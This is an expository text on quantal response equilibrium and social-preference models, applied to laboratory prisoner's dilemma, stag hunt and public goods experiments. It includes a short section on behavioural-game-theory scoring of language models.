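Rogers and colleagues had 74 undergraduates at Caltech and UCLA play 17 games once each, with a new randomly chosen partner for each game. Payoffs were two-digit numbers in all the games, so the stakes were roughly similar. When they fitted quantal response equilibrium to each game separately, the estimates of λ ranged from 0.03 to 0.98, except in two games where the estimate was infinite. Fitting a single λ to all the games together gave an estimate of 0.10.

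Estimating a separate λ for each game fits the data much better than using one λ for all of them. The log-likelihood was −1,329 assuming everyone chose at random, −1,192 with one λ and −1,134 with separate λs. If the sixteen extra parameters were unnecessary, they would be expected to improve the log-likelihood by about 8, but they improved it by 58. Rogers and colleagues rejected a common λ, but they warn that differences between the estimates are hard to interpret, because the effect of a given change in λ depends on how spread out a game's payoffs are.

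The prisoner's dilemmas that Gächter and colleagues ran in Nottingham show a similar pattern. With selfish utility and p = 0.5, the cooperation rates imply a λ of 0.0004 per unit of experimental currency in the game where cooperating cost least, in which 49% of students cooperated. In one of the games where only 28% cooperated (T = 800, P = 400, S = 180), the implied λ is 0.0036, nine times as high. The same students played both games for the same currency, so differences in units or people can't explain the gap. The students may have chosen less precisely in the first game. They may also have cared about the other player's payoff, which would matter most when helping cost little, and the selfish model can represent this only as a lower λ.

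Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of how noise varies between games, *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. They generated 2,416 games with two actions per player and payoffs of 1 to 50 cents, and collected 93,460 choices from online workers. Each worker played 20 different games against new opponents, with no feedback between games.

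Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict choices from the payoffs and used its accuracy as an upper limit. They then scored each theory's completeness, which is the share of the improvement from random guessing to this limit that the theory achieved. Nash equilibrium scored 22%. A logit model with the same noise parameter for every game scored 82%. This model also allowed for risk aversion and assumed that people expect their opponents to choose at random. When a second neural network set the noise parameter separately for each game, the score rose to 91%. A model in which players also thought about their opponents' reasoning rose from 86% to 96% when both the players' own noise and their beliefs about others' noise could vary by game.

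A fixed λ therefore works fairly well as an approximation, but people follow payoffs much more closely in some games than in others. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard the games are. They built a complexity index from the game features associated with noisier choices and tested it on 500 new games. People took longer to choose in games with a higher index and were less sure that they had made the best choice. Both correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24.

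In a 2024 preprint of the paper, Zhu and colleagues report a regression that explained a third of the variation in noise. Choices were noisier when a player's own payoffs were larger or more variable, which is consistent with Wilcox's model. They were also noisier when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, and less noisy when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. The largest coefficient was on the difference between the player's highest possible payoff and the opponent's.

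This last result may have little to do with difficulty. The model assumes that players care only about their own earnings, so if people with more to gain than their opponents sometimes give up money to help those opponents, the model treats their generosity as noise. The longer response times and lower confidence suggest that difficulty matters too, but we can't tell from them how much of the variation it explains.

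The study also illustrates the problem with units. The mean of Zhu and colleagues' noise parameter, which multiplies utility differences as λ does, was 9.28. Rogers and colleagues' estimate for all their games was 0.10, and Noti reports a best-fitting value of 1.05 for a set of games that people played for 200 rounds. Zhu and colleagues' parameter multiplies utility after an adjustment for risk aversion, whereas Rogers and colleagues' multiplies points, so their estimates don't show that online workers were 93 times as rational as students at Caltech and UCLA.

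There is less agreement about how much λ differs between people. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found that their model fitted significantly better when they let λ vary from person to person. Rogers and colleagues found no significant improvement in any single game, and a significant but small one, about 9 points of log-likelihood, when they combined all the games. The improvement was small even though the best-fitting distribution spread λ evenly between 0 and 0.24. Variation between people became more important when they assumed that everyone underestimates how closely others follow their payoffs, instead of assuming that players have correct beliefs.

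### Scoring language models

This last version of the model is called truncated quantal response equilibrium. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, used it to score 22 language models on 13 kinds of games, including prisoner's dilemmas. In their version, players have levels of reasoning k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, which follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ. Level-0 players choose at random. A player at a higher level assumes that everyone else is at a lower level than their own, and responds to this belief with λ = γk. Players at higher levels therefore reason further ahead and follow payoffs more closely.

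Jia and colleagues estimated τ and γ separately for each game, treating τ as a measure of reasoning ability and γ as an adjustment for context. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 ranked highest in most games, but some smaller models matched or beat them in others.

The choice of payoff units doesn't undermine this ranking. Using units a tenth of the size divides γ by ten and leaves τ unchanged, and all the language models faced the same payoffs within each game. The ranking is a problem because τ and γ can compensate for each other. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating loses exactly 1 point whatever the other player does (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), and suppose a language model cooperates in 20% of its trials. Each row of the table predicts exactly this rate.

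| Mean reasoning level τ | Scaling γ |
| --- | --- |
| 0.92 | infinite |
| 2 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.39 |

The same record therefore fits both a shallow reasoner that makes no mistakes above level 0 and a deep reasoner that often makes them. Jia and colleagues varied the context within their games, which should help to separate the two parameters. But Rogers and colleagues' estimates for people suggest that the problem can be serious. For the same group of students, τ ranged from 0 in one game to 51 in another. In that second game, γ was only 0.02, so a player at the average level had a λ of about 1. Ordinary quantal response equilibrium, which has no levels of reasoning, gave almost the same λ for that game, 0.98.

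A prisoner's dilemma is also a poor test of how far ahead a player reasons, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. One step of reasoning is enough to find the selfish answer, and further steps don't change it. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) points out that many of the games researchers use to measure strategic depth can't detect it beyond a certain number of steps. The paper introduces a new game and adapts three standard ones to avoid this limit.

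The scores also depend on the assumption that a language model tries to earn as many points as possible for itself. A high rank means that the model's choices were close to what this assumption predicts in the games tested, at a sampling temperature of 1, which adds some randomness. If training has made a model inclined to cooperate, it will score lower in a prisoner's dilemma however well it understands the game. Jia and colleagues found that GPT-4o appeared to reason better when the prompt gave it female rather than male traits, and they interpret this as bias. The payoffs were the same under both prompts, so the traits may have changed the model's goal rather than its reasoning.

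## Quantal response equilibrium in a one-shot dilemma

The logit rule turns a player's belief into a probability of cooperating, but doesn't determine what the player believes. Most of the examples so far assume p = 0.5. With λ = 1, players who hold this belief cooperate 18% of the time, so if everyone is like them, the belief is wrong. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) removes the inconsistency by requiring each player's belief to match how often the others actually cooperate.

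McKelvey and Palfrey define a QRE as a fixed point. Start with a list of choice probabilities, one for each action of each player. Calculate the expected utility of every action when the other players follow the list, then apply the logit rule to get a new list. If the new list is the same as the old one, it is a QRE. When two players choose between cooperating and defecting, this gives two equations, where p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities of cooperating:

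p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−λΔU₁(p₂)))

p₂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−λΔU₂(p₁)))

In experiments that pair people at random from one group and give them all the same payoffs, researchers usually look for a symmetric solution, in which p₁ = p₂. If f(p) denotes the right-hand side, which is the probability that a player with belief p cooperates, a symmetric QRE is a solution of p = f(p).

At least one solution always exists. The function f is continuous and lies strictly between 0 and 1, so its graph is above the diagonal at p = 0 and below it at p = 1, and must cross it in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for any finite number of players and actions.

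As λ goes to infinity, QREs approach Nash equilibria. If one action is worse than another by some amount g in the limit, the odds of choosing the worse action are roughly exp(−λg), which goes to zero. Only best replies to the other players keep any probability, as a Nash equilibrium requires. But some Nash equilibria may not be the limit of any QRE.

At λ = 0, the only QRE is for everyone to choose uniformly at random. As λ gradually increases, the equilibrium moves along a path called the principal branch, which in almost all games ends at a single Nash equilibrium. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, call this the logit selection, because it picks out one equilibrium in games that have several. A prisoner's dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, so the branch always leads there.

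### Solving the example game

In the example game ΔU = −(1 + p), so the symmetric QRE solves

p = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(1 + p)))

This equation can't be solved with ordinary algebra, but we can find p by repeated substitution. With λ = 1, players who expect 50% cooperation cooperate 18.2% of the time. If they expect 18.2%, they cooperate 23.5% of the time, and further rounds give 22.5%, 22.7% and 22.7%. The process always converges in this game because the slope of f is no steeper than 0.23 at any λ, so each round removes more than three quarters of the remaining error. For the same reason, the game has no other QRE, symmetric or not.

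| λ | Cooperation in QRE | Expected loss from cooperating in QRE | Cooperation with belief fixed at one half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1.50 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 1.34 | 32% |
| 1 | 23% | 1.23 | 18% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.10 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.65% | 1.01 | 0.06% |

The last column assumes that players always expect to lose 1.5 points by cooperating. In equilibrium, they know that the other player will probably defect, and cooperating against a defector loses only 1 point. Because the loss is smaller, they cooperate by mistake more often. At λ = 5, cooperation is about twelve times as common as in the last column, though still rare.

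When the loss shrinks as p rises, the QRE is instead lower than the response to a belief of one half. The two laboratory games that Goeree and colleagues analyze, introduced in the first section, show both cases. With λ = 0.4, the game in which ΔU = −(4 + p) has a QRE of 16%, compared with 14% for the response to a belief of one half. In the game in which ΔU = −3.5 + 1.5p, the QRE is 22% and the response is 25%. Participants in both experiments played many rounds with changing partners, so they could learn what others did. They cooperated 10 to 20% of the time in most rounds of the first game, and 20 to 25% of the time in the later rounds of the second. A single λ therefore fits both games well, though Goeree and colleagues warn that there is no general reason to expect this when the subjects and payment rules differ.

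The two columns coincide when R + P = T + S, because the slope of ΔU in p is then zero and cooperating loses the same amount whatever the other player does. A selfish player's beliefs then have no effect on their choice, and QRE is the logit rule applied to a known loss.

### Why selfish players never cooperate more than half the time

For a selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma, ΔU is negative for every belief about the other player's move, because cooperating earns less whatever that move is. If λ ≥ 0, then exp(−λΔU) ≥ 1, so the probability of cooperating, 1/(1 + exp(−λΔU)), is at most one half, with equality only at λ = 0.

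The proof doesn't require the belief to be correct, so the limit also applies to players who badly misjudge each other. It applies to groups whose members have different beliefs and different values of λ, because an average of numbers no greater than one half is also no greater than one half. The limit doesn't depend on the logit formula either. It only requires that people choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, as they do in the broad family of QRE models that Friedman and Mauersberger study. That assumption can fail if the errors systematically favor one action, and Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) show in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that QRE can then fit any behavior.

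In a single game, the selfish model can fit any cooperation rate p between 0 and 0.5, because setting λ = log(p/(1 − p))/ΔU(p) gives a positive λ at which p is the QRE. Rates of 5% and 45% both fit perfectly. To test the model properly, we need either a rate above one half or several games that must share one λ.

### Four games that differ only in the reward

Charness and colleagues ran an experiment with T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1, in dollars, and varied only the reward for mutual cooperation, which was 3, 4, 5 or 6. The 348 participants, in twelve sessions at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each played one of these games once with an anonymous partner from the same room. They had no earlier rounds to learn from and weren't paid for any other game.

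After choosing, the players guessed what percentage of the others had cooperated, and earned $3 if they were within five percentage points. They hadn't known this question was coming.

For these payoffs, ΔU = −1 + p(R − 6). The game with R = 5 has the same ΔU as the example game, and the game with R = 6 satisfies R + P = T + S. The last column of the table shows the QRE for λ = 0.27 per dollar, the single value that makes all the choices most probable under the selfish model.

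| Reward R | ΔU | Players | Cooperated | Average guess | QRE, λ = 0.27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −(1 + 3p) | 81 | 23% | 32% | 36% |
| 4 | −(1 + 2p) | 98 | 34% | 43% | 38% |
| 5 | −(1 + p) | 83 | 51% | 48% | 41% |
| 6 | −1 | 86 | 60% | 58% | 43% |

Noise can explain why some people cooperate and why more of them do so when the reward is higher. Raising R reduces the payoff a player loses by cooperating with a cooperator, so selfish players who make mistakes will cooperate more often. Noise could also account for either of the first two rates on its own, with λ = 0.69 for R = 3 and λ = 0.41 for R = 4.

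QRE with a single λ can't explain how much cooperation rose. If λ is 0.69 in all four games, the QRE cooperation rate rises from 23% to only 33%, while actual cooperation rose from 23% to 60%. With the best single λ, predicted cooperation is too high at low rewards and too low at high ones. Giving each game its own cooperation rate improves the log-likelihood by about 10, whereas three unnecessary parameters would be expected to improve it by 1.5.

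The 60% rate is above the limit for selfish players, but not by enough to be conclusive on its own. If all 86 players had tossed a fair coin, 52 or more would have cooperated about 3% of the time. The contrast between games is stronger evidence. The rate at R = 5 is what we would expect from coin-tossing, but people from the same university playing for the same currency were clearly not tossing coins at R = 3.

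The players' guesses are also hard to reconcile with the idea that selfish players cooperate by mistake. In the game with R = 6, a selfish player loses $1 by cooperating whatever the other does, so beliefs shouldn't affect the choice. But cooperators guessed on average that 68% of the others had cooperated, while defectors guessed 43%. In the other three games, a selfish player who expects more cooperation should cooperate less, because the expected loss from cooperating is larger. There too, cooperators expected much more cooperation than defectors did. Across all four games, only one of the 24 players who guessed below 10% cooperated, while all 12 who guessed 90% or more did.

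This pattern could arise because people want to cooperate with cooperators, because they assume that others are like themselves, or because they adjust their guesses to justify what they have just done. Charness and colleagues therefore asked another 199 people, who didn't play, to guess the cooperation rates. Their average guess rose from 46% at R = 3 to 63% at R = 6, so people expect higher rewards to produce more cooperation even when they have no choice of their own to justify. But this result can't establish whether the players' beliefs influenced their choices or the other way round.

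Charness and colleagues found that students with an extra 100 points on the SAT, a US college admission test, were about 3 percentage points more likely to cooperate, holding beliefs and the reward constant. If cooperation were mostly a mistake, we might instead expect students with higher scores to cooperate less. However, the estimate is imprecise, and SAT scores are only a rough measure of how well someone understands a game.

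Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated the games with rewards of 3, 4 and 6 and found the same ordering. They also ran a version in which mutual cooperation paid one player 4 and the other 6. The better-paid player loses only 1 point by cooperating, whatever the partner does. In the symmetric game with a reward of 4, 34.7% of players in the same role cooperated. The λ that reproduces this rate as a QRE predicts that 41% will cooperate when their own reward rises to 6, but only 36% did. The partner's payoff seems to matter too, and utility terms for other people's payoffs can represent this. Schneider and Shields point out that the original four games can't be used to tell which of these terms is right, because a higher reward raises both the total payoff and the lower of the two payoffs, and mutual cooperation always splits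 the money equally.

### Stated beliefs and steps of reasoning

QRE assumes that every player holds the same, correct belief. In the Charness experiment, beliefs were roughly correct on average. The mean guess was within 3 points of the actual rate in the two games with higher rewards, and about 9 points too high in the other two. But individual guesses varied widely, from almost nobody to almost everybody.

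A researcher who has asked people for their beliefs can use those in the logit rule in place of equilibrium beliefs. Choices are still noisy, but beliefs no longer have to be correct. The estimate of λ depends on which beliefs are used, even when the behavior is the same. For the 23% who cooperated at R = 3, QRE gives λ = 0.69. Using the average stated belief of 32% gives 0.60, and assuming that everyone thinks others are equally likely to cooperate or defect gives 0.47. The more likely players think others are to cooperate, the more they appear to lose by cooperating, so a lower λ explains the same rate of defection.

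People may report beliefs to fit their choices. Even if they didn't, using stated beliefs in a selfish model wouldn't let it predict cooperation rates above one-half, because that limit holds for all beliefs.

Models with limited steps of reasoning, such as the one Jia and colleagues fitted to language models, derive players' beliefs from assumptions about how people think. In the standard level-k model, level-0 players again choose at random, while players at each higher level make no mistakes and expect everyone else to be exactly one level below them. In a prisoner's dilemma with selfish players, everyone above level 0 therefore defects. All the cooperation comes from level 0, so a cooperation rate of 23% would mean that 46% of people were choosing at random. Changing the reward affects cooperation only if it changes the number of random players, so this model needs an extra assumption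 to explain the rise in the Charness experiment.

If each level responds with logit noise instead, level 1 plays the logit response to a belief that the other player cooperates with probability one half. The levels then match the substitution steps in the example game. With λ = 1, level 1 cooperates 18.2% of the time, level 2 23.5% and level 3 22.5%, compared with 22.7% in QRE. Distinguishing level 2 from QRE in this game would require thousands of players. When R + P = T + S, every level from 1 upwards has the same cooperation rate as QRE, so no sample could distinguish them.

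Researchers can tell the models apart in games with more actions. Goeree and colleagues describe an experiment in which two sellers chose prices between 60 and 160, and the one with the higher price sold a fifth as much. A level-1 seller with no noise would choose 90, and the average price in the first round was 88. Prices then fell as sellers learned that others were undercutting them, which a level-k model with fixed levels doesn't predict. Goeree and colleagues conclude that models of reasoning suit people playing a game for the first time, while QRE suits players who have had time to learn. By that standard, QRE is not well suited to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, even though the equilibrium is easy to calculate.

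### Several equilibria in a stag hunt

If we lower the temptation payoff in the example game from 5 to 2.5, defecting against a cooperator no longer pays, because mutual cooperation gives 3. The game is now a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria, and there is a third in which each player cooperates with probability 2/3. The expected-utility difference is

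ΔU = 0.5p − (1 − p) = 1.5p − 1

This is positive when p is above 2/3, so the one-half limit no longer applies. For λ below about 6.2 there is still only one QRE, in which players cooperate 40% of the time when λ = 1 and 0.7% of the time when λ = 5. Above about 6.2 there are three. At λ = 10, for example, the three cooperation rates are near zero, 73% and 99%. If players expect any one of these rates, their noisy responses produce that same rate.

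The two new equilibria appear together. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) proves that this is typical of coordination games with two players and two actions, where QREs away from the principal branch come in pairs and one of each pair is unstable. Here the unstable one is at 73% cooperation. If players expect slightly more cooperation than that, their responses push the rate up towards 99%, and if they expect slightly less, cooperation collapses.

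The principal branch leads to mutual defection, although both players would earn three times as much by cooperating. At λ = 0 each player expects the other to cooperate half the time, which makes ΔU = −0.25, so as λ rises they start to favor defecting. Each then expects less cooperation from the other, which makes defecting more attractive still. Game theorists call mutual defection risk-dominant here because, in a symmetric game like this one, defecting is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to do either. If T were 1.5 instead of 2.5, ΔU at p = 0.5 would be +0.25 and the branch would lead to mutual cooperation. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) also describes this link between the principal branch and risk dominance. It shows that the multiplicity of equilibria depends on how players form beliefs, since a game with two actions has a single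 equilibrium if they judge others from a sample of only one or two people.

The way the experimenter lists the options can change which equilibrium the branch selects. Hilbe (2011), in *Equilibrium notions and framing effects*, takes a coordination game in which both players earn 180 at one equilibrium and 90 at the other, and one player also has a safe option. The branch leads to the better equilibrium when the safe option is listed once, but to the worse one when it is listed twice, because at low λ that player then chooses it more often, which changes the other player's best response. In the example game, listing "defect" twice for both players lowers QRE cooperation from 23% to 14% at λ = 1 but does not change which equilibrium the branch selects.

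But a prisoner's dilemma with selfish players has only one symmetric QRE at any given λ. The equilibrium condition is log(p/(1 − p)) = λΔU(p). The right-hand side is a straight line that stays below zero, so any solution must have p below one half. Over that range, the left-hand side is a concave curve that rises from minus infinity to zero. It starts below the line and ends above it, so, being concave, it crosses the line exactly once. The model therefore predicts one cooperation rate for the whole group at each λ, whereas in a stag hunt with λ = 10 a researcher would also have to say which of the three equilibria the players had reached.

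## Utility terms that favour cooperation

The selfish model can't predict a cooperation rate above one half, but if players value something besides their own payoff, ΔU can be positive, which makes cooperating the better action. There are several ways to add this to the utility function, and each gives a different formula for ΔU in the example game (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0).

An altruist adds the other player's payoff, multiplied by a weight a, to their own. Cooperating then has utility 3 + 3a against a cooperator and 5a against a defector, because a player who gets nothing still hands the defector 5 points. Defecting has utility 5 against a cooperator and 1 + a against a defector. Weighting by the belief p and subtracting gives

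ΔU = p(3a − 2) + (1 − p)(4a − 1) = −(1 + p) + a(4 − p)

The first term is the player's own loss from cooperating. The second is the other player's gain, which is 4 points if they defect (5 instead of 1) and 3 if they cooperate (3 instead of 0).

Someone may instead dislike unequal outcomes. In the model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, a player loses α for every point by which the other earns more (envy) and β for every point by which the other earns less (guilt). Payoffs in the example game are equal when both players do the same thing and differ by 5 when they don't. Cooperating against a defector therefore has utility −5α, and defecting against a cooperator has utility 5 − 5β, so

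ΔU = p(5β − 2) − (1 − p)(1 + 5α)

A player with Kantian concern asks what would happen if both players acted as they do. The name refers to Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. This player puts weight κ on the payoff from both acting alike, which is 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and weight 1 − κ on the payoff they actually expect:

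ΔU = −(1 − κ)(1 + p) + 2κ

Such a player doesn't have to care about the other's payoff, or believe that their own choice influences the other's.

Warm glow is pleasure in the act of giving. Andreoni used it to explain why government grants to a charity only partly displace private donations. If cooperating brings a warm glow worth g points, ΔU is −(1 + p) + g. Under the logit rule, the warm glow adds λg to the log-odds of cooperating, regardless of how much the other player benefits.

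A reciprocal player's goodwill depends on what they expect from the other player. In a simple version, the altruism weight a rises with p, and it may be negative towards someone who will probably defect.

### How each term changes the game

When the altruism weight a is between 1/4 and 2/3, the dilemma becomes a game of chicken, in which each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. A player prefers to cooperate with a defector, giving up 1 point so that the other gains 4, but prefers to defect against a cooperator, because cooperating would give up 2 points for the other to gain only 3. Above 2/3, cooperating is better whatever the other does. Kantian concern produces the same changes at κ = 1/3 and κ = 1/2.

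Guilt has the opposite effect. If β is above 0.4, cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator, but defecting remains the better reply to a defector at any level of envy, so the players want to match each other. With β = 0.5 and no envy, ΔU is 1.5p − 1, as in the previous section's stag hunt. The same three equilibria therefore appear when λ exceeds about 6.2, even though the payoffs in points are those of a prisoner's dilemma.

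The table gives the symmetric QRE for several utilities, with every coefficient set to 0.5.

| Utility | ΔU | QRE, λ = 1 | QRE, λ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | −(1 + p) | 23% | 0.65% |
| Altruism, a = 0.5 | 1 − 1.5p | 55% | 61% |
| Kantian, κ = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5p | 56% | 69% |
| Guilt only, β = 0.5 | 1.5p − 1 | 40% | 0.7% |
| Guilt and envy, α = β = 0.5 | 4p − 3.5 | 3% | under 0.001% |

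The altruists cooperate more as λ grows. Their cooperation rate approaches 67%, because at that rate an altruist with a = 0.5 is indifferent between the two actions.

The last row shows that inequity-averse players can cooperate less than selfish ones. At p = 0.5, ΔU is −1.5 + 2.5(β − α), so inequity aversion raises cooperation only if guilt (β) is stronger than envy (α). Fehr and Schmidt assume that envy is at least as strong as guilt. Under that assumption, inequity aversion never raises cooperation among players who think the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and it can produce a cooperative group only if people already expect one.

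The terms also differ in how a player responds to a higher probability p that the other cooperates. Altruism multiplies the selfish slope of ΔU in p, R + P − T − S, by 1 + a, and Kantian concern multiplies it by 1 − κ, so neither can change its sign (as long as κ is below 1). Inequity aversion adds (α + β)(T − S), which can make a negative slope positive. In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, people who expected more cooperation cooperated more, although the selfish slope was never positive. Guilt, envy and reciprocity can all explain this. Altruism can explain it only with a further assumption, such as that generous people expect others to be generous too.

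### Why one game can't separate altruism from Kantian concern

At p = 0.5, altruism gives ΔU = −1.5 + 3.5a and Kantian concern gives ΔU = −1.5 + 3.5κ. The two formulas have the same form, so both reach indifference at 3/7. A group with a = 0.3 would therefore cooperate as often as a group with κ = 0.3 at every λ.

When beliefs are at one half, a and κ multiply the same quantity, (T + R − P − S)/2, in every prisoner's dilemma, so changing the payoffs doesn't help to tell the two motives apart. At other beliefs, the two multipliers differ by (1 − 2p)(R + P − T − S). A researcher therefore needs players whose beliefs differ from one half and a game in which R + P differs from T + S. In the example game, someone who is sure that the other will defect cooperates if a is above 1/4 or if κ is above 1/3. In the Charness game with a reward of 6, R + P equals T + S, so the two motives predict the same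 choices whatever people believe.

### Letting mistakes go both ways

Economists have tried to separate generosity from error mainly with public goods games. Palfrey and Prisbrey sometimes made it profitable to contribute, so that not every mistake would look generous. In their experiment in Barcelona, 48 students played in groups of four and received nine tokens each round. A contributed token paid V points to every member of the group, including the contributor, where V was 6 in the first half of the session and 10 in the second. A kept token paid its owner r points, and the computer drew a new r between 1 and 20 for each player in each round. A selfish player should contribute when r is below V and keep the tokens when r is above V.

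An altruist would still contribute when r is somewhat above V. Palfrey and Prisbrey therefore estimated the ratio r/V at which predicted contributions fall to half, which is 1 for a selfish player. The estimate was within 0.05 of 1 with or without experience, and whether or not players stayed in the same group. About as many individual estimates fell below 1, indicating spite, as above it, indicating altruism. When Palfrey and Prisbrey dropped the decisions in which contributing was profitable, the remaining contributions looked about as generous as those in earlier experiments.

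A similar experiment at Caltech shows how much the answer can depend on the model of errors. In *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993) found that a single cut-off of 1.1 misclassified the fewest decisions, 12.5% of them. But a probit model put the cut-off at 1.64 for inexperienced players and 1.40 for experienced ones, which makes the same choices look several times as generous.

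The Caltech students were also less generous than people in earlier experiments. Palfrey and Prisbrey checked whether their procedures were responsible by running a session in which everyone had the same fixed r/V of 3.33, as in the standard design. Contributions were high at first and then fell, as other laboratories had found. Varying the token values seems to reduce contributions, though they could not explain why. Estimates of altruism from experiments with varying token values may therefore not apply to games in which everyone faces the same payoffs.

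In *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments*, Palfrey and Prisbrey (1997) reported a warm glow that was small on average and varied between people, and they rejected altruism as an explanation.

### The equilibrium distribution of contributions

Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, worked out what QRE predicts when players can contribute any amount. Each of n players has w dollars, and each dollar contributed pays m dollars to everyone in the group. If a player has altruism weight a and gets a warm glow of g from each dollar given, contributing a dollar lowers their utility by

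c = 1 − m − g − am(n − 1)

Other people's contributions add the same amount to the player's utility whatever the player does, so they cancel in the logit formula. Beliefs therefore don't matter, and the equilibrium has an explicit solution. The probability density of contributing x dollars is

f(x) = λc exp(−λcx) / (1 − exp(−λcw)), for x between 0 and w

If c is positive, this is an exponential curve that falls from its highest point at zero, and the average contribution is less than half the endowment. If c is negative, the curve rises and the average is more than half.

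In the formula, group size n enters c only through the altruism term, so varying n offers a way to detect altruism. If people are altruistic, contributions should rise with group size because more people benefit. Group size should make no difference if contributions come only from noise and warm glow.

Anderson and colleagues fitted the model to existing experiments by Mark Isaac, James Walker and others, with groups of 4, 10 and 40. They used the last five of every ten rounds. They estimated a at 0.067 (standard error 0.001), which means a player would give up at most about 7 cents for someone else to gain a dollar. They estimated 1/λ at 2.6 cents (standard error 0.1 cents), so λ was about 38 per dollar. The table compares actual contributions with the formula's predictions from these estimates when m = 0.3, assuming a token is worth one cent.

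| Group size | Endowment | Predicted contribution | Actual contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 62 cents | 7% | 6% |
| 10 | 25 cents | 19% | 23% |
| 40 | 50 cents | 63% | 58% |

The fit is good, but part of the increase between the first two rows could be due to noise. Players in groups of ten had a smaller endowment, so they lost less by contributing a given share of it by mistake. The groups of 40 are better evidence for altruism, because a selfish player with logit errors contributes less than half on average whenever m is below 1.

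The model does worse when m is 0.75. The same estimates predict that contributions rise from 42% in groups of four to 56% in groups of ten, but Anderson and colleagues found no effect of group size at this value of m. They found no evidence of altruism when they used only these games. The standard errors are probably too small, because the same people made five decisions in a row in fixed groups and may have been responding to each other.

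When Anderson and colleagues added warm glow to the model, the warm-glow coefficient was −0.18 with a standard error of 0.10. The estimates of warm glow and altruism had a correlation of −0.98, so the two effects could hardly be distinguished. They also doubt that their results conflict with Palfrey and Prisbrey's. The warm-glow estimates from Caltech imply that people contribute when r is below V + 2.2, whereas an altruism weight of 0.067 in a group of four implies that they contribute when r is below 1.2V. These rules give clearly different predictions for only three of the combinations of r and V in the experiment.

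### Separating the loss from the benefit

In *Private costs and public benefits*, Goeree and colleagues varied the return to the contributor separately from the return to everyone else. They gave 32 students a sheet describing ten games, played in groups of two or four. In each game a player had 25 tokens, worth 5 cents each if kept. Each contributed token paid the contributor 2 or 4 cents and each of the other group members between 2 and 12 cents. The students made all ten decisions without learning what anyone else had done, so they could not reward or punish other people's earlier choices. A die roll then determined which game counted for payment.

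Suppose contributing a token loses the player L cents and gives the others G cents in total. The log-odds of contributing one more token rather than stopping are then

λ(−L + aG)

Reducing L by one cent raises the log-odds of cooperation by λ, and increasing G by one cent raises them by λa. Dividing the second effect by the first gives the altruism weight a. Selfish players who make logit errors respond to L but not to G.

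In an ordinary public goods game, everyone gets the same return from a contributed token. Raising that return lowers L and raises G at the same time, so either change could explain higher contributions. A researcher could still separate a from λ, but only by assuming that the formula correctly predicts the overall level of contributions.

| Own loss per token | Others' total gain per token | Group size | Average contribution (of 25) | Predicted |
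| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 cents | 6 cents | 4 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| 3 cents | 6 cents | 2 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| 3 cents | 18 cents | 4 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| 1 cent | 2 cents | 2 | 6.7 | 10.2 |
| 1 cent | 4 cents | 2 | 12.4 | 10.7 |
| 1 cent | 6 cents | 4 | 10.7 | 11.3 |
| 1 cent | 6 cents | 2 | 11.7 | 11.3 |
| 1 cent | 12 cents | 4 | 10.6 | 13.1 |
| 1 cent | 12 cents | 2 | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| 1 cent | 18 cents | 4 | 14.3 | 14.8 |

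The predictions use Goeree and colleagues' maximum likelihood estimates of 0.10 for the altruism weight (standard error 0.01) and 19 cents for 1/λ (standard error 3). The altruism weight is close to the one from the Isaac and Walker data, but choices were about seven times as noisy, perhaps because these students had no earlier rounds to learn from. The standard errors were calculated as if all 320 decisions were independent, although each student made ten of them.

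A model with warm glow instead of altruism fitted worse, with a log-likelihood of −1,020.2 compared with −1,011.3. When Goeree and colleagues included both, the warm-glow coefficient was −0.10 with a standard error of 0.10, and the altruism weight rose to 0.14. This is stronger evidence against pure warm glow than the earlier data could give, because the design varies what others receive while keeping the contributor's loss fixed.

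It is less clear that the response to L comes from error. The students contributed similar amounts whenever the ratio of L to G was the same. When the loss was half the others' gain, they contributed 4.9, 7.7 and 6.7 tokens, and when it was a sixth, 10.5, 10.7 and 11.7. Altruists who made no errors but had different values of a would also respond this way, since each contributes whenever L/G is below their own a. The logit model with a single a predicts higher contributions when both amounts are small, and its prediction is furthest off in the game with a loss of 1 cent and a gain of 2.

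But consistent altruists with this utility would contribute all their tokens or none, while the median contribution was between 5 and 17 tokens in every game. In Breitmoser's comparison, randomly varying altruism alone also failed to explain these data. Goeree and colleagues, however, found large differences between people. When they estimated a separate weight for each student who contributed at least once, the weights ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 and averaged 0.12.

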